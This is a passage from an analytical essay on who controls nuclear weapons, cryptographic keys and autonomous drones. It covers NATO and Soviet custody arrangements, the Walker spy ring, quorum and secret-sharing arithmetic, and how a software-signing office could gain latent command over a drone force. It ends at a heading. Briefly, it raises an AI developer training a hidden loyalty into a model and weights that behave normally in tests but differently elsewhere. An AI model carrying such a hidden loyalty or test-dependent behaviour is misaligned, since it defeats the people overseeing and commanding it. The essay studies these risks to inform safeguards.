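International law was also an obstacle to Ukraine's claim that it temporarily owned the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and it had no category for a state that owned nuclear weapons but could not use them. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* identifies the treaty's clear categories as the main obstacle to the claim.

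In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. The last of them left in June 1996. While Ukraine held the warheads, it could neither direct a launch nor reliably veto one, but Russia couldn't peacefully recover them without Ukraine's cooperation, which gave Ukraine some leverage in the negotiations.

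### Belarus and the newer arrangements

Belarus also gave up its inherited warheads in 1996, but in March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there. He said Russia had adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry them and supplied Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. He compared the arrangement to NATO's and said Russia would keep control of the weapons. In December 2025 Russia announced that its Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, was on duty in Belarus.

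President Alexander Lukashenko has claimed a say in any decision to use the weapons. If Belarusian pilots are to carry them, he could probably refuse to send the pilots, as a NATO host could. If Russian units fire them from Belarus, his say depends on Moscow keeping its word. To fire a weapon on its own, Belarus would presumably need the warhead from the 12th Main Directorate and the codes from the General Staff.

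NATO's arrangements have also grown. In June 2025 Britain said it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, with British pilots carrying American bombs. Britain would not have the independent control over these bombs that it has over Trident. President Emmanuel Macron has said he is open to basing French nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries, provided the French president alone decides whether to use their weapons. The host country would hold no codes and supply no pilots, so it could not prevent their use by withholding either.

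The table compares the main cases. It assumes that the locks work and that each side's people obey their own government.

| Arrangement | Who could block use? | Who could fire? | What would the host have if it seized the weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | Either government | Only the two together | Both the missiles and their warheads |
| American bombs for allied aircraft | Either government | Only the two together | Aircraft and locked bombs |
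| Former Soviet missiles in Ukraine | Moscow, and perhaps Kyiv through the crews | Moscow | Complete missiles, but no codes |
| Russian weapons in Belarus | Russia, and Belarus if its own forces are to deliver them | Russia, or the two together if Belarusian forces deliver them | Warheads and some launchers, but no known codes |

### How long would the codes protect a seized weapon?

The advantage of holding the codes is greatest in the first hours after the host seizes a weapon. The host can't use it, and the owner can demand it back, threaten the host or send troops. A PAL may only delay the host, so it is most useful to an owner who can act during the delay. In this sense, Schlesinger's plan to quietly remove the weapons from Turkey was part of the same protection as the PAL.

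After that, the host gains some advantages over time. Its engineers can study the weapon undisturbed. The owner can no longer send a team to recode a bomb, so it can't replace a code that later leaks.

But nuclear weapons also need maintenance, including new parts when the old ones expire. Without a supply of parts, a host's weapon could start deteriorating before its engineers had made any progress. Ukraine had the weapons for years but lacked the money and facilities to make use of that time. A country with its own nuclear weapons industry would have much better prospects but less reason to steal a bomb.

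A host might benefit from a seized weapon even if it never unlocked it. Other governments could not be sure that the lock would hold or that nobody had given the host the code, so they might have to negotiate as if the weapon worked.

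## What did the Walker spy ring show about people who hold keys?

The US Navy took about 17 years to find out that John Walker, a communications specialist, was selling its keying material to the Soviet Union. Keying material is the secret settings or numbers that make cipher machines and code systems work. Walker sold copies and the Navy kept the originals, so nobody noticed a loss, whereas a government soon finds out if an ally seizes one of its weapons. The keys protected naval messages, not weapons, but the people who looked after them did much the same work as those who handle nuclear codes.

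ISCAP, a US government panel that hears appeals over classified documents, has released part of an internal National Security Agency (NSA) history that describes Walker as a communications centre operator and cipher technician who supplied keys from 1968. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) puts the start no later than 1967. Walker lost his access when he retired in 1976 as a senior warrant officer, according to USNI News (2014). By then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, who did the same kind of work in the Navy and went on copying keys for Walker to sell. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who stole documents from the Navy.

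The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. His ex-wife had reported him the previous November. No audit had exposed the ring, so it might have lasted longer without her report. The Soviets had paid him more than a million dollars.

### Why a key was worth more than a message

Someone who steals a key learns more than someone who steals a single message, because they can read everything the Navy sent with that key, including messages they never saw. Soviet listeners could record the Navy's radio signals themselves and read them once the keys arrived.

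The Navy used two main cipher machines, the KW-7 for messages between ships and shore stations and the KW-37 for broadcasts to the whole fleet. It had set up only two basic networks for them, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific. A key copied on one ship therefore probably decrypted the messages of many other ships in the same ocean.

A well-designed cipher machine could not protect messages once the people who held its keys sold them. Rijmenants (2025) writes that the designers of the KL-7, a cipher machine used by the US military and NATO, meant it to resist attack even if an enemy knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy therefore depended entirely on the key, and in the 1960s two American warrant officers independently sold the Soviets both the design and the key lists. One of them, Walker, supplied KL-7 key lists for nearly 17 years, according to the Crypto Museum, a website about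 cipher machines.

The Soviets probably had a KW-7 as well. In January 1968 North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, with a working KW-7 aboard. According to the NSA history, there is ample indirect evidence that the machine ended up at a research centre south of Moscow. With the machine and Walker's keys, the Soviets would have had the same equipment as the Navy's operators.

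The NSA's worry about the KW-7 was that the Navy was sending about six times as many messages over its circuits as the agency thought safe, which might have let an enemy break the cipher by mathematics alone. NSA engineers began designing an extra circuit board to prevent this, but it would have done nothing against someone who had bought the key. Separately, before it had heard of Walker, the NSA learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and then concluded in a study that keys were highly vulnerable.

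It is unclear how much the Soviets read. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that thousands of people had worked on the material and had deciphered over a million messages. In 1994 a Russian who claimed to have run the work said he had a staff of 25 and a low daily output. A million messages over 17 years would be about 160 a day, which would not have needed thousands of people. Yurchenko was therefore probably wrong about the size of the staff, even if he was right about the number of messages.

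Smith, a US Navy captain, thought many messages were months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them and so had little tactical value. He believed the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about American technology and tactics. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion. A month after the arrest, the head of the Navy had said the problem was under control, but that was before Yurchenko defected.

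### Alone with an expired key

Navy documents from after Walker's time describe how a key list reached a ship. The NSA produced most of the lists, and the Navy tracked them through numbered accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Billet Specialty* explains that the commanding officer was responsible for the ship's account and appointed a custodian in writing. The custodian received the lists, locked them up, issued them to the radio operators and destroyed the old ones. The Navy used receipts for each transfer, counted the stock regularly, and recorded on forms when each day's key was destroyed.

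Once a key had expired, the person in charge of it had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker, and later Whitworth, copied the expired key cards before destroying them as required. Every few months Walker left a batch of copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect.

His paperwork could have been entirely accurate, because the forms dealt only with originals. An inspector could have used it to confirm that a key had arrived, that it was in the safe on the day of the count and that someone had destroyed it on time, but not whether anyone had copied it. In Time's *Why the Ship of State Leaks*, the retired admiral Thomas Moorer complained that it was easy to take out a numbered document over lunch and photocopy it.

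If Walker had withheld or changed a key, his ship's machines would have been unable to communicate with everyone else's, and somebody would have asked why within hours. Learning the keys didn't affect the ship's communications, so he could do it for years.

Laura Heath, a US Army major, examined the case in a 2005 master's thesis. In her abstract, which Schneier (2009) reprints in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she argues that far too many people had access to the keys and that the auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory," of detecting copies. She also blames the division of responsibility among many organizations, which left gaps between them.

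In comments on an earlier post by Schneier (2005), some readers who said they had worked in naval communications complained that Heath's thesis confused the KW-7 with the machine the Navy used for fleet broadcasts. The NSA history suggests they were right, but the ring sold keys for both machines, so the mistake does little to weaken her argument about custody.

Smith blamed people more than the system, because he thought the NSA's procedures would have kept the keys safe if everyone had followed them. Heath has the better argument on copying, at least if one person could be alone with a key for part of those 72 hours, because that person could copy the key and still meet the deadline and fill in the form truthfully.

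Smith also believed that proper background checks should have ensured that custodians were honest. But a check before someone gets access cannot reveal a crime that person has not yet thought of. After the arrests, Richard Stilwell, a retired general, led the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), said that the greater threat came from people whom a foreign service recruited after they had been cleared. The Department of Defense had spent relatively little on rechecking people it had already cleared.

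Until 1975, the department required special authorization for anyone who handled cryptographic material. It dropped this requirement because the scheme covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to achieve little. By 1985, according to the commission, the department formally monitored only people with access to nuclear weapons for trustworthiness and stability, so it supervised a sailor who guarded a nuclear weapon more closely than one who held cryptographic keys.

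Soviet ships kept turning up at the right time and place to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, privately wondered whether the Navy's communications were secure. Investigators usually blamed careless talk instead. Smith suspected that the NSA was reluctant to doubt its own systems. He pointed out that even if the agency had replaced those systems, Walker and Whitworth would have passed on the changes.

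### Could the Soviets have sent false orders?

The Navy used the same key to encipher and decipher a message, so a stolen key could in principle be used to forge messages as well as read them. To send a convincing false message, though, the Soviets would have needed a key that was still in force. The ring mainly supplied used keys, and months could pass between deliveries. A custodian could have removed this obstacle by copying keys stored in the safe for future use. Even with a current key, the Soviets would have had to transmit on a circuit that the ship was listening to, in the right format, without the real sender noticing. They would also have needed a separate authentication code if the order required one.

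Public accounts of the case describe the Soviets reading messages, not sending them. A false order might also have revealed that they had the keys and lost them a very good source. By contrast, the danger of a stolen software signing key is that the thief can approve new software, though they can't read anything with it.

### Did Walker sell nuclear codes?

According to the NSA history, Walker was delivering documents that his son had stolen from the Navy when the FBI caught him. The website Station HYPO claims that he was about to pass the Soviets authentication codes for launching American nuclear missiles, which is doubtful given what he was delivering. Walker had also left the service nine years earlier, so any codes from his own career would have been long out of date.

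Neither the readable parts of that history nor Smith's article mentions the sale of any nuclear authentication or unlock code. Censors removed several passages about the damage, so this doesn't prove that the ring never sold one.

From 1977 at the latest, an authentication code alone would not have launched a Minuteman missile. But until American ballistic missile submarines got coded safes in 1997, a false order with the right authentication code might have persuaded a loyal crew to fire.

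The authenticators did have one protection that Walker's key cards lacked. They stay sealed until a crew needs to check an order, so a custodian who opened one early to copy it would leave a broken seal. Radio operators had to unseal their keys for daily use, and after that no seal could show whether anyone had copied them.

### Two people, then fewer people

The Stilwell Commission recommended that nobody normally work alone where there was Top Secret material. It also wanted to bring back special authorization for cryptographic work, for a smaller group than before, whose members would have to agree to take a lie-detector test if asked. According to the NSA history, the Walker case led to a 1988 decision to emphasize two-person control of keys.

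A commenter on Schneier's post, who described himself as a retired Navy cryptologist, recalled that most of the safes had a second safe inside. Half the staff knew the combination to the outer lock and the other half knew the inner one, so somebody from each group had to be available at all times, which he called a "scheduling nightmare".

Two-person control would have made Walker's copying much harder, because a colleague would have been present while he had the cards. It might not have stopped him, since he did recruit a colleague. But he would have needed an accomplice wherever he worked, and anyone he approached might have reported him.

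The Navy also divided its communications among four oceans instead of two, which should have reduced the number of messages any one key would open, whether or not the person holding it was honest.

The NSA promised to speed up the introduction of machines that could receive their keys electronically. If a key travels in encrypted form from one machine to another, the receiving custodian has no readable card to photocopy. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* (2017) describes a system that can generate, distribute, account for and destroy electronic keys automatically. The same system also tracks physical keys, which have not disappeared, and the Navy Reserve's *COMNAVRESFORCOMINST 2280.3E* (2024) still includes plans for emptying a vault in an emergency.

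Strict custody can also keep keys from the people who need them. *The Communications Security Material System*, a Marine Corps University paper, reports that differences in policies, procedures and attitudes about keys caused many problems for the Marines before and during the 1991 Gulf War. The Army, which ran its own programme, had fewer. The paper called for a more flexible system.

Electronic delivery shifts power from the custodian on a ship to whoever runs the equipment that generates and sends the keys. Walker and Whitworth could copy only the keys that reached their own posts. Someone with the same intentions at the centre might be able to copy keys for many networks at once, or send out the wrong ones. However, far fewer people work there, and the department could watch a few hundred people closely even though it gave up on supervising hundreds of thousands of key handlers in 1975.

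## Can a key holder command, or only refuse?

John Walker gave the Soviet Union the means to read the US Navy's messages, but public accounts don't suggest that he or his buyers ever sent a false one. Giving away a key and using it to issue orders are different powers, and which of them a custodian has depends on what else the custodian can access.

### Five powers

The table lists five things a custodian could do with a weapon's code, from the weakest to the strongest.

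| What the custodian does | Kind of power | What it takes besides the code |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the code | Veto | Nothing, unless someone else has a copy |
| Discloses the code | Neither, though the recipient may gain directive power | A recipient who can reach the weapon or its crew |
| Forges an order | Directive | A channel to the crew, a plausible strike plan in the right format, and a crew that believes it |
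| Changes the codes to lock others out | Veto over everyone else, and sole directive power if the custodian can also send orders | Access to the weapon or to the equipment that recodes it |
| Alters what the weapon does | Directive | Access to the weapon's targeting data or software, and a way past the checks on them |

Forging an order leaves the real commander in place, and he may be able to cancel the forged order with a second message. Changing the codes prevents this, because the weapon no longer accepts the commander's codes. Changing the codes therefore ranks above forgery, even though on its own it only stops the weapon from working.

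A custodian who alters what the weapon does may not need to forge anything. Suppose a technician secretly changed a missile's target. The president could order a lawful strike, the officers and crews could carry it out correctly, and the missile would still go to the technician's target. But the technician would have to wait for a launch order that might never come. A machine that chooses its own actions might not need a launch order, so the people who sign its software could have more power than any nuclear custodian.

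A veto can sometimes work a little like the power to command. If a president is considering several strikes and a custodian will release the code for only one, the president has to choose between that strike and none. But a custodian with only a veto can't initiate a strike, because someone else has to want to use the weapon.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

A government can limit all five powers by dividing a code among several people. Under a quorum, any k of the n holders can command by acting together, and any n − k + 1 can block by refusing, because fewer than k remain.

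The number of key holders needed to carry out an order and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. If n stays the same, requiring one more person for a conspiracy to succeed means that one fewer person is needed to obstruct a lawful order.

| Rule | Holders needed to command | Holders needed to block | Chance that a lawful order fails | Chance that enough holders would misuse the weapon |
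|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 27% | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.02% | 0.003% |

The percentages are only an illustration. They rest on the assumptions that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable or refusing when a lawful order comes and a 1% chance of being willing to misuse the weapon, that holders do not influence one another, and that the code alone is enough to use the weapon.

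Requiring all three key holders to agree, instead of any one of them, makes misuse about 30,000 times less likely, but more than a quarter of lawful orders would then fail. The 3 of 7 rule makes both misuse and failed lawful orders less likely than the 2 of 3 rule does, so a government can ease the trade-off by adding holders.

This works only if the holders are independent of one another. Walker recruited a colleague and two relatives. One bomb might kill seven officers on the same base, and they might all obey the same general, who would then control the weapon.

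Each Minuteman squadron has something like a 2-of-5 quorum in which each crew has one vote, so four crews would have to withhold their votes to prevent an immediate launch. A crew needs both its officers to vote, so four officers could be enough if they belonged to four different crews. Six officers who made up three whole crews would not be enough, because the other two crews could still launch.

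### Who hands out the shares?

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that any k holders can rebuild it while k − 1 learn nothing about it. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each needs only one number.

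The simplest version, for k = 2, uses a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets the height at one other point. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, three holders get 11, 15 and 19. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For larger values of k, the method uses curves that take more points to determine. Shamir also used arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, which makes every possible secret equally likely to anyone with too few shares.

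Shamir thought a good choice was n = 2k − 1, such as 2 of 3 or 6 of 11. Under the 6 of 11 rule, the scientists could lose five shares and still recover the secret from the other six. An enemy who stole five of those six would learn nothing about the secret.

But somebody has to draw the line. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls this person the dealer. The dealer knows the secret before anyone else has a share, and the holders can't tell from their shares whether the dealer kept a copy. A dealer who did keep one can act alone, however many holders the rule requires. In the basic scheme, a dishonest dealer could also hand out shares that don't fit together, and the holders might not find out until they needed the secret.

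Shamir notes that the dealer can add a share without changing the others, and can issue a whole new set for the same secret so that stolen old shares can't be combined with the new ones. A government would need to do both, because custodians retire, die and lose their shares. But anyone who can add a share without help must know the line, and therefore the secret.

An official who appoints the holders can control the weapon without knowing the secret. Under a 3-of-7 rule, he could replace three holders with people who will do as he asks and then use the weapon, or replace five and prevent anyone else from using it. The departing holders might also keep copies of their shares. Shamir points out that a share is gone only when its owner has made it inaccessible "even to himself".

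Someone who can change the rule has an easier route, because he can reduce k to one. He could also leave k alone and hand out the shares unequally. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. An ordinary executive has one share, a vice-president has two and the president has three. Any three executives can sign together, but the president can sign alone. An outsider who knew only the three-share rule might wrongly assume that a cheque required three people.

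A government could require a larger quorum to replace holders or change the rule than to use the weapon. If use required three of seven holders and changes required five, an official would need to win over five holders before he could rewrite the rule. But if a war killed three holders, the remaining four could not appoint replacements, though they could still use the weapon.

Dividing a secret stops protecting it once the shares are combined. Shamir's cheque machine combines three shares into a temporary copy of the company's signing key and later destroys that copy. The executives have to trust that whoever built the machine did not make it keep the copy.

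### Always, never and civilian control

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver developed a theory of the trade-offs in the always/never rule, which requires that weapons always work when lawfully ordered and never be used without authorization. Meeting one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. In a quorum, "always" fails when too few holders respond to a lawful order, and "never" fails when enough of them to meet the quorum conspire.

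Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which political leaders keep the weapons and the decisions about their use, from delegative control, in which lower commanders have the weapons and some freedom to decide when to use them. He describes American custody as assertive in the first years after the Second World War, delegative by 1958 and more assertive again by 1962, the year Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks made a mixture of the two possible, because leaders could send the weapons to distant bases and keep the codes.

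Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, says he has used Feaver's two categories extensively but thinks they hide how much a country's controls can change during a war. He believes Pakistan stores its weapons in pieces in peacetime. If India's army mobilized, Pakistan would probably assemble some of them and authorize the troops holding them to fire, in case India cut Pakistan's communications. A custodian of stored parts could therefore veto their use until the weapons were assembled, but probably not afterwards, and the troops would gain directive power. China seems to plan to keep central control until very late in a war, perhaps even after a nuclear attack. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that handing over control early makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

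*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) adds a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. Requiring a quorum doesn't ensure this, because civilian control depends on who the key holders are, and three colonels can satisfy a 3 of 3 rule as well as three elected politicians can.

Tight rules may also fail in practice. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) describes a "paradox of control". The more leaders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find ways around the rules, and the leaders may never find out. Three holders tired of being called in at night might put all their shares in one safe. The rule would still be 3 of 3 on paper, but anyone who could open the safe would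 have the whole code. The enable codes that Minuteman crews kept beside them before 1977 may be a real example, since McNamara believed he had put effective locks on those missiles.

### Is a nuclear custodian's power only a veto?

Feaver's testimony gives some support to the idea that nuclear custodians can only refuse. He told senators that even a president who wanted to strike first "would require lots of people cooperating with him", and that their questions would slow him down (The Washington Times, 2017). A code clerk would presumably need those people too. At the same hearing Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, said that the armed forces could refuse an illegal launch order (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*, 2017). They must also refuse an order that doesn't come from the proper authority, which would include one from a custodian.

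But most of the people who would question an order work near the president, not in the launch centres. Kehler's written statement (2017) says that he and other senior leaders were responsible for resolving legal doubts on the crews' behalf, and that crews "must have complete confidence" in the result. This is reasonable, because two officers underground can't review a war plan in a few minutes, but it also means that a false order sent from a command post would bypass the people best placed to challenge it. The crews would still have to be convinced that the order was genuine, and they would judge that mainly by whether the codes were right.

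Cold War presidents authorized some senior commanders to launch on their own in an emergency. Feaver and Geers write that there were up to seven of these commanders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Each was given everything required for a legitimate launch order, because the authority would have been useless without it. They point out that such a commander could therefore also make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. His legal authority applied only in certain circumstances, but he had latent command outside them because his practical ability to order a launch didn't depend on them.

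There was some evidence for this risk. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had headed Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off.

The view that key holders can only refuse is about right for couriers, for the code controllers on missile bases and probably for the National Security Agency, since none of them is known to have a way to send orders to the crews. It is wrong for command-post officers who have both the codes and a way to send orders, although the crews must still believe them.

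The view becomes weaker as governments remove people from the process. Someone with a bomb's unlock code still needs a pilot and a ground crew. Someone with all the codes for a Minuteman missile needs to deceive two launch crews, or possibly one. If Blair is right that the Soviet General Staff could fire missiles by remote control, its officers didn't need to persuade any crews. If a machine fired whenever it received a valid code, anyone who had the code and could reach the machine could command it.

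Feaver told the senators that it had been technically possible for decades to take people out of the launch sequence altogether, and that every generation of leaders had considered this "foolhardy in the extreme". Governments therefore partly choose the limits on what nuclear custodians can do, and one that valued speed more could choose differently.

A state that automated its launch could try to replace the crews with a quorum of code holders, so that removing the crews didn't leave one person in charge. A quorum would protect against one rogue custodian, provided nobody controlled the issuing of codes, the appointment of holders or the quorum rule. It would protect less well against an honest mistake by the holders. The Soviet officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the 1970s did so because they recognized the mistake, and a machine that checked only whether the codes were valid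 could not have done the same.

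## Does signing a force's software amount to commanding it?

A quorum of code holders controls an automated weapon only while the weapon's software accepts their codes. Someone who can replace the software can replace the codes, the holders and the quorum rule. Many modern machines guard against this by installing only software with a valid digital signature, so whoever can produce that signature has considerable control over what the machine does.

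### How a machine accepts an update

Suppose an army wants to update its drones. Engineers write the code, and a computer turns it into a package that the drones can run. The signing office then signs a digest of the package with its signing key, the private key used to mark software as approved.

The package and the signature travel to the drone by radio, cable or memory card. The drone calculates the digest and uses a public key in its memory to check whether the signature matches. If it does, the drone installs the package. If anyone has changed the package on the way, the check fails and the drone discards it.

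The stored public key often corresponds to a root key, the signing key from which all other keys in the system get their validity. The holder of the root key might never sign an update but can choose which keys do, much as an official might appoint the members of a quorum.

An update can change almost anything in the drone's memory. It can replace the model weights, which are the numbers an AI system learns in training and uses to decide, for example, whether an object is a tank. It can add to the target library, which describes what the drone may attack, or redraw the area where it may attack. It can also change the list of commanders whose orders the drone accepts.

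### What the United States requires

NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains the signing rules for national security systems, which by law include equipment that is part of a weapon. The agency is replacing older signature methods because an enemy with a powerful enough quantum computer could break them and sign updates without stealing a key.

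The change is most urgent for firmware, the basic software built into a device, because its method of checking signatures often can't be changed during the life of the system. With some exceptions, new purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, and the new methods become compulsory everywhere at the end of 2031. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) did not expect major revisions to the list of approved methods.

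The NSA's preferred method for signing firmware uses a different part of the key for each signature, and the signer must never use the same part twice, so the signing hardware has to keep count. An auditor should be able to compare that count with the list of approved updates and find out whether the office has signed anything extra, though perhaps too late to stop an unauthorized update. The Navy's forms could never have revealed John Walker's photocopies in this way.

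The agency has not generally approved threshold signatures, in which several people each hold part of a signing key and sign together without ever assembling it. Threshold signatures would avoid a weakness of Shamir's cheque machine, which briefly contains the whole key. An army could get much of the same protection by building drones that require two ordinary signatures from two offices, but the FAQ does not include this requirement. It covers how hard a signature should be to forge, not how many people must agree before an office signs.

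### The argument for latent command

The argument that a signing office has latent command over an autonomous force runs as follows:

1. The machines do what their software makes them do, and the software also determines whose orders they accept.
2. They install any package that has a valid signature.
3. One office can sign a package without anyone else's agreement.
4. Nobody else can stop the package from reaching the machines and taking effect.
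5. Therefore that office can make the force act, or choose who commands it, though no law gives it this power.

Signing a Minuteman missile's software would not amount to commanding it, because its crews decide whether to accept an order and a software update cannot reprogram them. For a force without crews, the answer depends mainly on whether one office can sign alone and whether anyone else can stop what it signs.

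Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones that release weapons only if two of three named officers sign the order. Each drone has a file containing the three officers' public keys and the number of signatures required. One office signs all updates, including new versions of that file.

An army could program its drones to fire only when two of three officers sign the order, with a file on each drone listing the officers' keys and the number of signatures required. If the army lets a single office sign that file, the office could sign a version that lists only its own key and requires one signature. Every drone would accept the office's signature and install the file. The drones would then fire on the office's orders and reject the officers' orders. The office therefore has the power to take sole command of the drones from the moment the army lets it sign the file alone, even though the written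 rule requires two officers.

In the earlier illustration of quorums, each holder had a 1% chance of being willing to misuse a weapon, so the chance that two of three officers would do so was about 0.03%. If the signing office also has a 1% chance, the total rises to about 1.03%, nearly 35 times as much. Adding more officers would hardly help, because the office's 1% would remain even if the army required five of nine.

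A takeover might also be hard to reverse. If an update can replace the public key that the drones use to check later updates, an attacker could install a new key. The drones would then no longer accept repairs signed by the army, and technicians might have to collect the drones and reset them by hand.

The army could design the drones to reject a new list of officers unless two of the current officers have signed it too. But if the office can still change the code that reads the list, it can sign a version that skips this check. So the check would have to be in a part of the drone that the office can't update, and the army would then have to trust whoever made that part.

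### Objections that move the power to another office

A signing clerk may never see the software, because signing equipment often receives only its digest, and the clerk can't tell from that what the software does. He can refuse to sign, but he can't use the digest to send the drones anywhere, so signing doesn't give him command of them. The army is no safer for this, because the drones will install any software whose digest he signs, and whoever decides which digests he receives can therefore direct them.

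The signers usually don't write the code. Teaching a drone to recognize different targets takes skilled engineers, although changing the names in a file takes very little skill. If the signing office approves whatever the engineers send, the engineers have the power instead. So does anyone who can tamper with their work before it is signed, as intruders did at the software company SolarWinds. An AI developer that trained a hidden loyalty into its model might have it too.

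Having separate offices write and sign the software limits both offices if the signers inspect the code and build the package themselves. A dishonest engineer then has to deceive the signers, and a dishonest signer needs an engineer's help with anything complicated.

### Objections that limit the argument

An update has no effect until it reaches the drones. If they are in storage and technicians load their software by cable, the signing office needs the technicians. They may help without knowing it, though, because their job is to install packages with valid signatures. Delivery limits the signing office more if a separate organization runs the network and has to agree to each update, and not at all if the office runs the network itself.

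The owner of a network can also gain a veto, as Ukraine found in October 2026. Its forces guide some drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* reports that the receivers began cutting out above 100 miles per hour (about 160 km/h), which hampered strike drones and the fast interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said that both services again worked above 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

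Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US military and ultimately President Trump decided on any limits. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Ukraine's access to Starlink was up to Musk. Officials told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, but CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited sources who blamed Musk. CBS News could not establish how the order was carried out, so it may not have involved a software update. Whoever imposed the limit stopped some of the drones from working, though none of these accounts suggests that anyone took control of them. For at least ten days, Ukraine could not be sure whom to ask to lift the limit.

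Testing catches some changes more easily than others. A tester who compared the old list of officers with the new one would see the difference at once. Model weights are much harder to check. They can run to billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret, and a model might behave normally in every test but differently in a situation nobody thought to try.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures in autonomous weapons can be hard to detect. It also criticizes the Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, which calls for a review after model updates but doesn't define which updates are "substantial" enough to need one. An office might therefore be able to avoid a review by describing its change as minor.

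Even good tests restrain the signing office only if it can't ignore the results. The army could require a second signature from the testers, who would sign only the exact version they had tested. If the testers were independent of the signing office, the office could no longer act alone, and the argument that it holds latent command would fail.

A large army may buy drones from several makers, each with its own signing key, which limits how much of the army one office could take over. An office that signs for 1,000 drones might control only a small part of the army. This protection is weaker if all the makers use the same targeting software, or if their keys all depend on one root key.

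It also matters whether several signers are responsible for different machines or for the same one. The NSA expects products to receive signed code from a variety of signers. If any of five signers could change a drone's list of commanders, one signer could do so without the others' approval. Adding signers makes a drone safer only if they must agree on a change.

Finally, a unit might refuse an update, unless its machines install updates automatically. To refuse wisely, the unit must be able to tell a dangerous update from an urgent repair. It must also manage without the updates it refuses, which is seriously difficult for America's allies.

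### Can allies do without American software?

In March 2025, after Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, was less direct and pointed to denials by Belgian and Swiss officials, according to its *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Belgium's chief of defence had said he had "no indication" that it was possible and that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst, as saying the United States can't take control of an F-35 remotely either.

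The denials may well be true, but the United States doesn't need a kill switch. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) found no evidence of one and argued that ending American support would soon have much the same effect. Almost every operator depends on an American-controlled network for maintenance and for loading mission data files, which contain information about enemy air defences. Without these files, the aircraft is easier to detect and shoot down.

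An American unit prepares the files for eleven countries, which pay the full cost. US policy doesn't allow those countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States. They can't easily use tests to check American software, because the United States both supplies the files and decides where anyone may test them.

Israel is the only operator known to have negotiated its way out of most of this dependence. It can install its own software, operate outside the network and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

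In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested another way around the maker's control when he said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking means making a device accept software that its maker has not approved. Tuinman gave no details, and Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, noted that he may have been speaking figuratively. Trevithick added that an ally that jailbroke its jets would still need spare parts and help with mission planning, and would be more likely to lose both.

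Outsiders have little chance of checking Tuinman's claim. Independent researchers can't get access to the aircraft, according to Ken Munro, a security tester cited in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (Thubron, 2026).

American control over an allied F-35 therefore amounts to a slow veto. The pilot takes orders from his own government and decides whether to fire. False mission data might mislead him, but the United States can't use an update to order him to attack. An imported drone that chose its own targets would have no pilot to refuse, so a foreign supplier who signed its software might be able to direct its attacks as well as prevent them.

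### Should an update cancel permission to fire?
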